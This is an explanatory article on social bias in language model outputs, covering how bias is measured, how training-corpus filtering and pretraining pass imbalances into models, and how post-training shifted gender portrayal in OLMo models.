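# Social Bias in Language Model Outputs: Where It Comes From and Whether Sampling or Ensembling Reduces It

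## What social bias in generated text is and how it is measured

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model portrays or treats people according to their social group, such as their gender, race, age or religion. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use language models to write stories and letters of reference, answer questions and sort job applications. One story about a female nurse is not evidence of bias, but if nearly every nurse in a thousand stories is a woman, the model has a tendency. Researchers want to know where the tendency came from and whether anything removes it. People often hope that drawing many answers, or combining the answers of several models, will cancel it out. How far that can work depends on how a model produces text.

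### From corpus to output

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

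Suppose that after "The engineer picked up" a model gives "his" a probability of 0.6 and "her" 0.2. About three times as many stories will then continue with "his" as with "her". The chosen word makes matching names and pronouns more probable at every later step, so one early draw can fix a character's gender for the whole story. Each run draws from the same probabilities, so running the model repeatedly makes the preference easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

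The probabilities come from training. Developers first collect a training corpus, the text from which the model learns. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studies OLMo 3, a model for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. Its post-training has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instructions with example responses, direct preference optimization on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Sampling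 happens after training, each time somebody sends a prompt. Bias can enter, grow, shrink or change direction at any of these points.

### Portrayal and decisions

A model can be biased in how it portrays people, such as who appears as the engineer and in what tone, or in what it decides about them, such as who gets the interview. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) uses the field's usual names for the resulting harms. Representational harm occurs when a model depicts one group less favourably than another, and allocational harm occurs when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly.

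In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) measured bias in portrayal by having ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied a male or female name each time and matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. US census figures show no systematic age gap between working women and men that could account for this.

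*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested for bias in hiring decisions by asking fourteen models whether to advance an applicant to a phone screen. It used 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no clear gap. Bias in a model's decisions can therefore favour either group, including the one that people usually discriminate against.

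How a model portrays people can affect decisions about them. When Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the résumés it had written, older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Portraying women as younger therefore lowers their scores, although young women did score higher than young men.

A model's bias can also differ from one kind of output to another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the applicant's apparent gender and ethnic group. The models were given the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men, while the written recommendations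 used more words of warmth for women. By contrast, most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested preferred women for the phone screen. The two studies used different cues and largely different models, so they do not contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one output would get the wrong general impression.

### Counting, swapping and BBQ

The most direct way to measure portrayal is to ask for the same open-ended text many times and count who appears in it. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, in 75 separate sessions per occupation and model. Software inferred the character's gender from the name, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.77% of 3,000 stories. A gender share estimated from 75 independent stories has a standard error of up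 to about six percentage points, so small differences for a single occupation mean little. Other studies count gendered pronouns or run a classifier over the text to score its tone. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) argues that stories can expose assumptions that stay hidden in constrained tasks such as reviewing job applications.

To measure bias in a model's decisions, researchers take one case, change only a name, a pronoun or a date, and compare the answers. Labour economists developed the method by sending matched fictitious applications to real employers. Gao and colleagues used it to measure a gap of 2.12 percentage points between White-named and Black-named candidates across 24,024 pairs. In most pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer, which adds nothing to the gap. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The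 difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always took its most probable answer and random sampling could not create a difference within a pair.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when the text does not give the answer. It has 325 templates that expand into 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias and two combinations of them. In one, the new members of a book club meet two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". A companion version adds a sentence that gives the answer, to test whether a stereotype can override plain evidence. Each question is also asked in the opposite form (who was *not* forgetful?),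 so that a model that picks the 78-year-old both times is not mistaken for one that relies on the stereotype.

For the ambiguous questions the score is

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

where accuracy is the share of questions answered "unknown" and r is the stereotyped share of all the other answers. The score runs from −100, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to +100, when every answer follows it. Take a model with 90% accuracy and r = 0.8. The score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. In terms of a hundred questions, the model answers "unknown" to ninety, follows the stereotype in eight and goes against it in two, and the score is simply eight minus two.

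Because of that subtraction, the score can hide how often a model guesses. A model that answers "unknown" only 40% of the time, with r = 0.55, also scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 6. It makes unsupported guesses about people six times as often as the other model, but only slightly more than half of them follow the stereotype. The score should therefore be read alongside accuracy. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 reached at most 67.5% accuracy on ambiguous questions, and up to 77% of their errors followed the stereotype. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, measured higher accuracy, between 78.9% and 98.7%, for six openly available models.

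### The choice of reference

BBQ and name-swapping tests both come with a standard for an unbiased result. The correct answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown", and two applicants who differ only in name should get the same reply. When researchers instead count how often a group appears in generated text, they have to choose a baseline. If 70% of the doctors in a model's stories are women, whether that is a bias depends on the baseline, such as an equal split, the share of women among real doctors, or their share among doctors in the training corpus.

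The choice of reference can determine whether a model counts as biased. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) cites US labour statistics in which about 4% of construction and extraction workers are women. A model that puts women in 4% of its stories about such workers has no bias when measured against those statistics, but a bias of 46 percentage points when measured against an equal split. If women made up 10% of such workers in the model's training corpus, the same stories would also show bias amplification, meaning a larger group imbalance in the output than in the reference. Jiang and colleagues compared real outputs with both the labour statistics and an equal split, prompting each model 100 times per occupation. For US occupations, the share of women in Qwen2.5-7B's outputs was on average 13 percentage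 points from the labour statistics and 31 from an equal split. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B was closer to an equal split (27 points) than to the statistics (31 points).

Chen and colleagues' stories show that comparing outputs with a single reference can support two conclusions about bias. In all ten models' stories, the share of men was lower than in the US workforce, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points across the occupations. By that measure, the models lean towards women. Yet the order of occupations from most male to most female remained largely stereotyped, matching people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems better than it matched the actual workforce.

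Labour statistics and the corpus can also each supply more than one baseline for comparison. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, used a figure of 46% women for the job of cleaner, which averages janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A model that made 46% of its cleaners women would match that average, but the share would be too high for janitors and far too low for maids. In the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues counted 7.7% more female than male words, but the passages that mention specific occupations mostly concern men.

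No calculation can determine which reference is right. A tool that estimates the make-up of a workforce should match labour statistics, while a publisher of schoolbooks may well want an equal split. A study should name its reference, because the claim that a model "over-represents women" has no definite meaning without one.

### Weaknesses of the measures

Most of these studies sort people only into women and men, so their results leave out nonbinary people. Labour statistics use the same two categories, and Keita and colleagues used only "she/her" and "he/him". The sorting is also sometimes wrong. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of the stories in which they had specified the character's gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns to count. The classifier they used instead identified the specified gender in 90.5% of cases and the opposite one in 5.5%.

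Tone is harder to score than gender. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) ran two popular sentiment analysers on text from GPT-2, an early model. One rated passages about women slightly more positive than those about men, and the other rated them slightly less positive. A toxicity classifier rated text about women 1.07 times as toxic as text about men after ten generated tokens and 1.43 times as toxic after fifty. Some of the text it classified as toxic described a woman as the victim of a crime rather than insulting her.

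Swapping one detail about a person usually changes others too. A name hints at education, income and citizenship as well as race. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) dropped a test of age bias because changing the career dates also changed how much experience the applicant seemed to have. Keita and colleagues checked their own design for this problem, because their male and female versions differed in descriptive wording ("decisive" against "empathetic", for instance) as well as in name, title and pronouns. When both versions used the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the regular recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the senior expert's. Where the researchers could detect that effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

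The form of the question also affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them made about as much difference as the demographic group did.

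BBQ avoids some of these problems but has others. Each category uses a few dozen templates about stereotypes current in the United States, and Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove a model is unbiased. Luo and colleagues add that telling the model to choose "unknown" whenever it is unsure can make the results on ambiguous questions look better than they should. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect bias score of zero on those questions but get every question that has an answer wrong. Bias tests also cover other languages poorly. In the literature up to the end of 2024, Gamboa and colleagues found no bias tests for five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese.

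Perhaps the most serious weakness of these tests is how little their prompts resemble real use. Gao and colleagues gave models a short structured profile and required a one-word reply, whereas an employer might supply a full résumé, a company description and a list of requirements. That difference can change the result. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic hiring context, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

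## How imbalances in the training text pass into a pretrained model

Pretraining fits a model to its corpus, so the model's biases start with who wrote that text and whom they wrote about. Most large corpora consist mainly of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers often add sources they consider well written, such as Wikipedia, books and news sites. None of these sources is a representative sample of what people write, and they are even less representative of how people live.

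### Who writes, and what goes without saying

The sources that developers have trusted most come from a narrow set of authors. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews what was known about them. Wikipedia has a persistent shortage of women editors and covers rural areas thinly. The ten people its English edition mentions most often include seven US presidents and only one woman, the British monarch. Another popular source consisted of web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of this collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were British and American news outlets.

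Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume. They usually call a male mechanic just "a mechanic". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this habit in the captions of LAION, a public collection of web images used to train image generators. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics.

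Suppose that 10 of 100 pictured mechanics are women. At those rates, about 7 captions will mention a woman and 27 a man, so counting gendered words would put the share of women at about 20%, twice the true figure. Of the 66 captions that leave gender out, only about 3 describe women, which is 5%, or half the true figure. A model can learn both frequencies, and which one shows up in its output depends partly on whether the prompt mentions gender.

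### Filters and blocklists

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, pornography and abuse, and developers remove much of it before training. Quality filters keep text that resembles trusted sources, and harm filters drop text that contains certain words or that a classifier rates as toxic. Both kinds of filter can change who appears in the corpus.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and it scores a document by how closely its wording resembles those trusted sources. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points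 lower than those without. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sites or to literary prizes, so the filter mostly measured similarity to a certain kind of formal prose.

Word blocklists are a cruder kind of filter. C4, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, was filtered with a list made up largely of sexual terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Data Caricatures* by comparing C4 with a version made without the blocklist. A classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it. The list removed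 37% of these documents but only about 8% of the whole corpus. Most of the 16 automated filters the team tested were also more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

The absolute counts are less reliable. When native speakers checked a sample, they found recognisable features of African American Language in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Even if all the classifier's labels were correct, African American Language would make up only 0.07% of C4. Some of the text that did have these features was song lyrics or social media posts by companies imitating the style. Such a corpus gives a model little of this language to learn from, and some of that text poorly reflects how people talk.

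For gender, the size of the effect depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering for harmful text. They then ran seven published filters on samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed. The last column follows from their counts for all groups, Western and non-Western.

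| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Word list, mostly slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

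The harm filters removed text about women at a higher rate than text about men, but they removed so little that women's share barely changed. The quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. Most of the imbalance existed before any filtering, though the 21.5% figure may be too low because Wikidata lists more men than women.

Harm filters may have more effect on the contexts in which women appear. Among Western women, the filters removed text about pornographic actors more often than text about any other occupation, even though this was not one of the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Removing this material could make a model portray women in a less sexualised way, so a higher removal rate for a group isn't bad in itself, but it is a problem if the filter also removes harmless text.

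*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training text, starting from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In that set, the list of sexual terms flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. The rates for transgender and cisgender people were 77% and 49%. These rates apply only to the flagged set, and the chance that filtering removes an ordinary sentence about a woman is much lower. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often on a random sample.

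### Why prediction copies frequencies

Pretraining turns the proportions in this text into the model's probabilities. For a given context c, the training procedure tries to make the following quantity, called the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

loss(c) = − Σ_v q(v | c) · log p(v | c)

Here q(v | c) is how often token v follows context c in the corpus, and p(v | c) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when p equals q. Suppose that after "The engineer said that" the corpus continues with "he" 70 times and "she" 30 times. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69, and one that exaggerates the imbalance to 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. Training therefore penalises a model for being either less or more biased than its corpus. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities of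 a perfectly fitted model will produce "he" after this context 70% of the time.

A real model can exaggerate the imbalances in its corpus, rather than just copy them as this account predicts, because most contexts longer than a few words occur only once. The model cannot look up how often "she" followed a sentence it has never seen, so it has to generalise from similar ones. If an occupation seldom appears with a pronoun, the model will infer much of its gender association from the words around it and from other occupations that share those words. For example, if a rare trade appears among pipes, vans and building sites, the model may treat it as more male than the few passages about it would justify.

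*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) tracks this process in a small model of an older type, using copies saved while it trained on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. After about four passes through the text, a single number in the model's representation of each word could distinguish female from male words with around 90% accuracy. That number mainly separated female words from all other words. This fits earlier work in which a language model treated masculine as the default and predicted a feminine word only after explicit evidence for it. The model also linked "nurse", which occurs 783 times in the corpus, to women earlier in training than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. The researchers suspect that the difference in frequency explains the delay. If larger models behave in the same way, women should be most disadvantaged where there is little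 evidence, but a model this small cannot show whether they do.

A model's output can also be more skewed than its training text because of how software turns the model's probabilities into text or decisions. If the software always picks the most probable word, a 70% preference for that word becomes 100% in the output, even though the model has learned the proportions correctly.

### What counts as amplification

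The simplest measure of bias amplification is a subtraction:

amplification for a group = its share in the output − its share in the corpus

If women make up 70% of the nurses in the corpus and 80% of the nurses in a model's stories, the result is +10 percentage points for women. If they make up 30% of the carpenters in the corpus and 20% in the stories, it is −10 points for women, which means +10 for men. Both stereotypes have grown, yet the average of +10 and −10 is zero. Some studies therefore measure the distance from an equal split and subtract the corpus distance from the output distance:

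|output share − 50| − |corpus share − 50|

This gives +10 for both the nurses and the carpenters, but the formula can also mislead because it ignores the direction of the bias. If women's share of an occupation rises from 40% in the corpus to 65% in the output, the formula gives 15 − 10 = +5, which suggests that the model strengthened the bias when it actually reversed it. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this by leaving out occupations where the bias changes direction.

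An equal split can also be a misleading reference when one group dominates the whole corpus. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, give an example from a collection of labelled photographs. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so ovens count as male under a measure centred on 50%. But men appear in about 71% of all the pictures of people, so ovens are skewed toward women relative to the collection as a whole. The same problem arises in text. If women account for 30% of the gendered mentions in a corpus and 45% of those for a particular occupation, the occupation looks male against an equal split, even though women's share is 1.5 times what it is in the corpus overall.

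Wang and Russakovsky also showed that a single technical choice, the cut-off for labelling someone a man, can account for nearly all of a system's measured bias amplification. An image-labelling system had appeared to amplify gender bias by 0.040 on a standard measure. It labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. After they moved the cut-off so that the system predicted the right overall number of men, the measured amplification fell to 0.001. Hardly any of the original amplification had come from exaggerated links between men or women and particular objects.

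### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

Comparing a language model with its training corpus requires access to both, which few developers give. The Allen Institute for AI does, and in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used its three-trillion-token Dolma corpus and OLMo 7B, an earlier model than the previous section's OLMo 3. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often the occupation shared a sentence with female words such as "she" or male words such as "he". Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share in the corpus was lower than their share of US workers in that occupation.

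The researchers wrote 23 prompts that leave gender open, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", with some praising or criticising the worker. They used four sampling settings and generated 50 texts for each combination of prompt, occupation and sampling setting. This produced about a million texts from the base model and just over three million in total, including those from two fine-tuned versions. They classified a text as female or male if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, and discarded texts with mixed or no gendered words.

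The stereotype score is the average distance from an equal split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. The corpus scored 0.25, which corresponds to a typical ratio of 75 to 25. The base model scored 0.35, or 85 to 15. Occupations with more women in the corpus also tended to have more women in the output, for every type of prompt and all four sampling settings.

Across sectors, the pattern looks more like a general shift towards men, which a masculine default would produce, than a simple exaggeration of each stereotype. Women's share fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, by 14.1 in installation and repair, and by 12.6 among healthcare practitioners. It also fell by 5.6 points in personal care, where the corpus leans towards women, and this brought the sector closer to an equal split (from 0.08 to 0.02). Cleaning was an exception, where women's share rose by 2.7 points.

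A sector can score close to zero even when every job in it is heavily segregated, because sector scores seem to come from pooling all the mentions first. Cleaning, for example, scores only 0.02 in the corpus, although one of its four occupations is homemaker. At 84.8% women, homemaker alone would bring an average of the four occupation scores to nearly 0.09. Pooling would explain the lower score, since female homemakers would offset male janitors.

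### Amplification or a mismatched comparison

The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is amplification only if the corpus sentences and the generated texts are comparable. Seshadri and colleagues found that such comparisons can be badly misleading in image generation. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of people in 62 occupations from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. The generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an equal split than the training images.

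Much of this gap came from which training images the researchers compared with the model's output. Nearly 60% of the training captions stated a gender, but the prompts never did. Women made up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions stated a gender. They made up 10% in images whose captions, like the prompts, did not, which was the same as their share in the generated images. When the researchers compared the output only with images whose captions left gender out, the average gap fell to 8.66 points. When they also required the captions to be worded like the prompts, it fell to 4.35.

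When they then used the training captions as prompts, the gap shrank to 0.68 points. Most of those captions state a gender, which the model followed, so the 2.05-point gap for captions without one is more informative. Both gaps were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the model did amplify gender bias, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

The same objection applies to text, including the method of Thaler and colleagues. They count only corpus sentences that contain a gendered word, including those in which the writer mentioned a woman because she was unexpected. Their prompts mention no gender. As with the mechanics, the count could make the corpus look more balanced than the passages that the prompts resemble.

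A gendered word near a job title may also refer to someone other than the worker. In "The plumber told her the price", "her" is the customer. Suppose 10% of the plumbers in a corpus are women, but half of the gendered words near "plumber" refer to other people, 40% of whom are women. Counting all the gendered words would then suggest that 25% of the plumbers are women. A model that matched the corpus by making 10% of its plumbers women would seem to underrepresent women by 15 percentage points. This error pulls the corpus figures for most male-dominated jobs towards an even split and makes the model look more biased by comparison.

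Discarding texts that mention both women and men could also distort the output figures. In a set of 100 stories, for example, 40 might be about a woman and 60 about a man. If half of the women's stories also mention a husband, a son or a male boss, and none of the men's stories mention a woman, the rule leaves 20 stories about women and 60 about men. Women's measured share is then 25% instead of 40%. If stories about men more often mention the other gender, the rule overstates women's share.

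None of this proves that OLMo 7B copies Dolma exactly. The masculine default is one reason to expect some real amplification, and the image generator still showed a little after the best available matching. But the ten-point rise in the stereotype score should not count as a measurement of amplification. The link between the two occupation rankings is firmer evidence, since an error that shifts all occupations in the same direction leaves their order intact. A better test, modeled on the caption test, would cut off passages from the corpus just before the first pronoun for the worker and compare the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" with the pronouns the writers used.

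### Is bias inevitable?

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that no language model of the present kind can be free of social bias, because training rewards a model for matching its corpus. A language model is by definition an attempt to approximate the probabilities of human text, and a better model approximates them more closely. To do this well, it has to capture much of what shapes the text, such as grammar and knowledge of the physical world. People's prejudices also shape the text, and nothing in the training objective distinguishes them from the rest.

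Resnik illustrates this with three facts about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. The other two are only facts about the present. Nobody minds if a person or a program uses blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but it would be offensive to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the corpus, all three facts are patterns of words that occur together, and nothing in next-token training makes a model treat them differently.

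Resnik expects later training to have only a limited effect on bias. This training adjusts the same internal representations, and developers limit how far the model may move from its pretrained state to avoid damaging its useful abilities. He proposes instead building systems that keep a word's stable meaning separate from what happens to be true of the people it describes.

The most serious objection is that the corpus contains the missing distinction. People write that it is rude to assume the woman is the nurse, that a stereotype is unfair, or that an employer broke the law. A model has to predict those sentences too, and could learn from them which inferences people consider acceptable. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that pretrained models fail to learn this, and that a model can describe the difference when asked. He doubts that we can learn much from such descriptions, and cites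 work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in flattering terms but still showed prejudice against people who write in their dialect.

The objection refutes the claim that a model *cannot* tell acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones, but it weakens the rest of the argument less. A base model that could draw this distinction perfectly would still give "she" a high probability after "the nurse said that", because this lowers its loss. Pretraining may teach the distinction, but it doesn't reward the model for applying it when writing about nurses. That reward has to come from elsewhere, such as later training, which can build on the distinction if the model has already learned it.

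The argument explains why a base model should resemble its corpus, but not how large the resulting bias is or which groups a finished product will favour. Most of the newer hiring models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names, which nobody could have predicted from the corpus alone. Resnik limits his conclusion to general-purpose models trained on a vast and unselected sample of human text, and accepts that a more carefully chosen corpus might produce less bias. He also reports finding almost no systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models, as opposed to laboratory tests that show a potential for harm.

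### Does pretraining outweigh fine-tuning?

Resnik's pessimism about later training would be better supported if models kept their pretraining biases regardless of how they were trained afterwards. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10% death rate. The 32 biases they tested include stereotyping and favouring one's own group, but most have nothing to do with social groups.

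The experiment fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. The researchers scored each resulting model on all 32 biases and compared the profiles. Models with the same pretraining had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

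A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a good deal. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges valid arguments, the two base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the models fine-tuned on swapped instructions were biased in the same direction as the original fine-tuned model with the same base. The bias therefore seems to have been "planted" in the sense that pretraining determined how each model would respond to fine-tuning, although the bias itself was barely measurable beforehand. A base model that shows little bias on a test may still become a biased assistant after fine-tuning.

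OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their corpora, so the result does not show that the text is the cause. In the main experiment, the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place than full fine-tuning would. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned, however, so the lighter method cannot be the whole explanation.

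In OLMo 7B, however, gender bias changed direction with fine-tuning. The base model under-represented women in most occupations, while the version with the most fine-tuning over-represented them, although men's jobs still had a larger share of men than other jobs did.

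## How post-training changes the biases of a model

OLMo 7B's gender bias reversed during post-training. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but strongly affects how an assistant answers. Developers usually combine three post-training methods, and each can change how a model portrays social groups.

### The three methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers to instructions, using the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining. The model therefore again learns to match the frequencies in its training data, which now consists of a few million answers written by people or other models. If most of the example stories about engineers feature women, the model's stories will shift towards women, whatever the web pages used in pretraining contained.

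Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case the result is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where y is a complete answer, r(y) is the reward implied by the raters' choices, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters slightly favour stories about women, so that these earn 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.1, the odds that a story is about a woman rise by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7. The raters need not have thought about gender at all. If they like warm prose, and the model writes more warmly about women, the odds shift in the same way.

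In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The rewards are unrelated to social groups, but training changes the same parameters the model uses to write stories and give hiring advice, so its associations with those groups can change as a side effect.

### OLMo 3 after each stage

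Gadhia and colleagues tested four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the base model and the model after each of the three stages. Each version wrote short life stories about fictional workers, with and without a university education, in 15 occupations ranging from carpenter to secretary. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that let the model choose it.

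When the models were free to choose a worker's gender, every post-trained version wrote about women more often than the base model did. The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, but a 5% share only to 14%. The base model already overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers drew their 15. Post-training widened that gap, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

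The order of the occupations remained stereotyped. Across the four versions, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The odds were therefore more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter, a much larger difference than the threefold shift from post-training.

Some of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts. A base model cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person text that ended with the opening words of a story, while the later versions received a direct instruction. The three post-trained versions shared the same prompts and are easier to compare, but their estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62. The evidence for a steady increase from stage to stage is therefore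 weaker than the evidence for an increase over the base model.

The fine-tuning data offer no obvious explanation, since their 7.7% surplus of female words is far too small and their passages about occupations lean male. But these counts could easily miss the cause, because the researchers labelled gender in the users' instructions, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model on the responses. A small group of examples can also strongly affect one kind of output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

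The counts also leave out some of the fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute first fine-tuned this version of OLMo 3 on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The instruction data that followed included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. All ten models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote about women more often than labour statistics would predict, so OLMo 3 may have learned to do this from the models that wrote its training examples. Nobody has tested this by retraining OLMo 3 without those models' answers.

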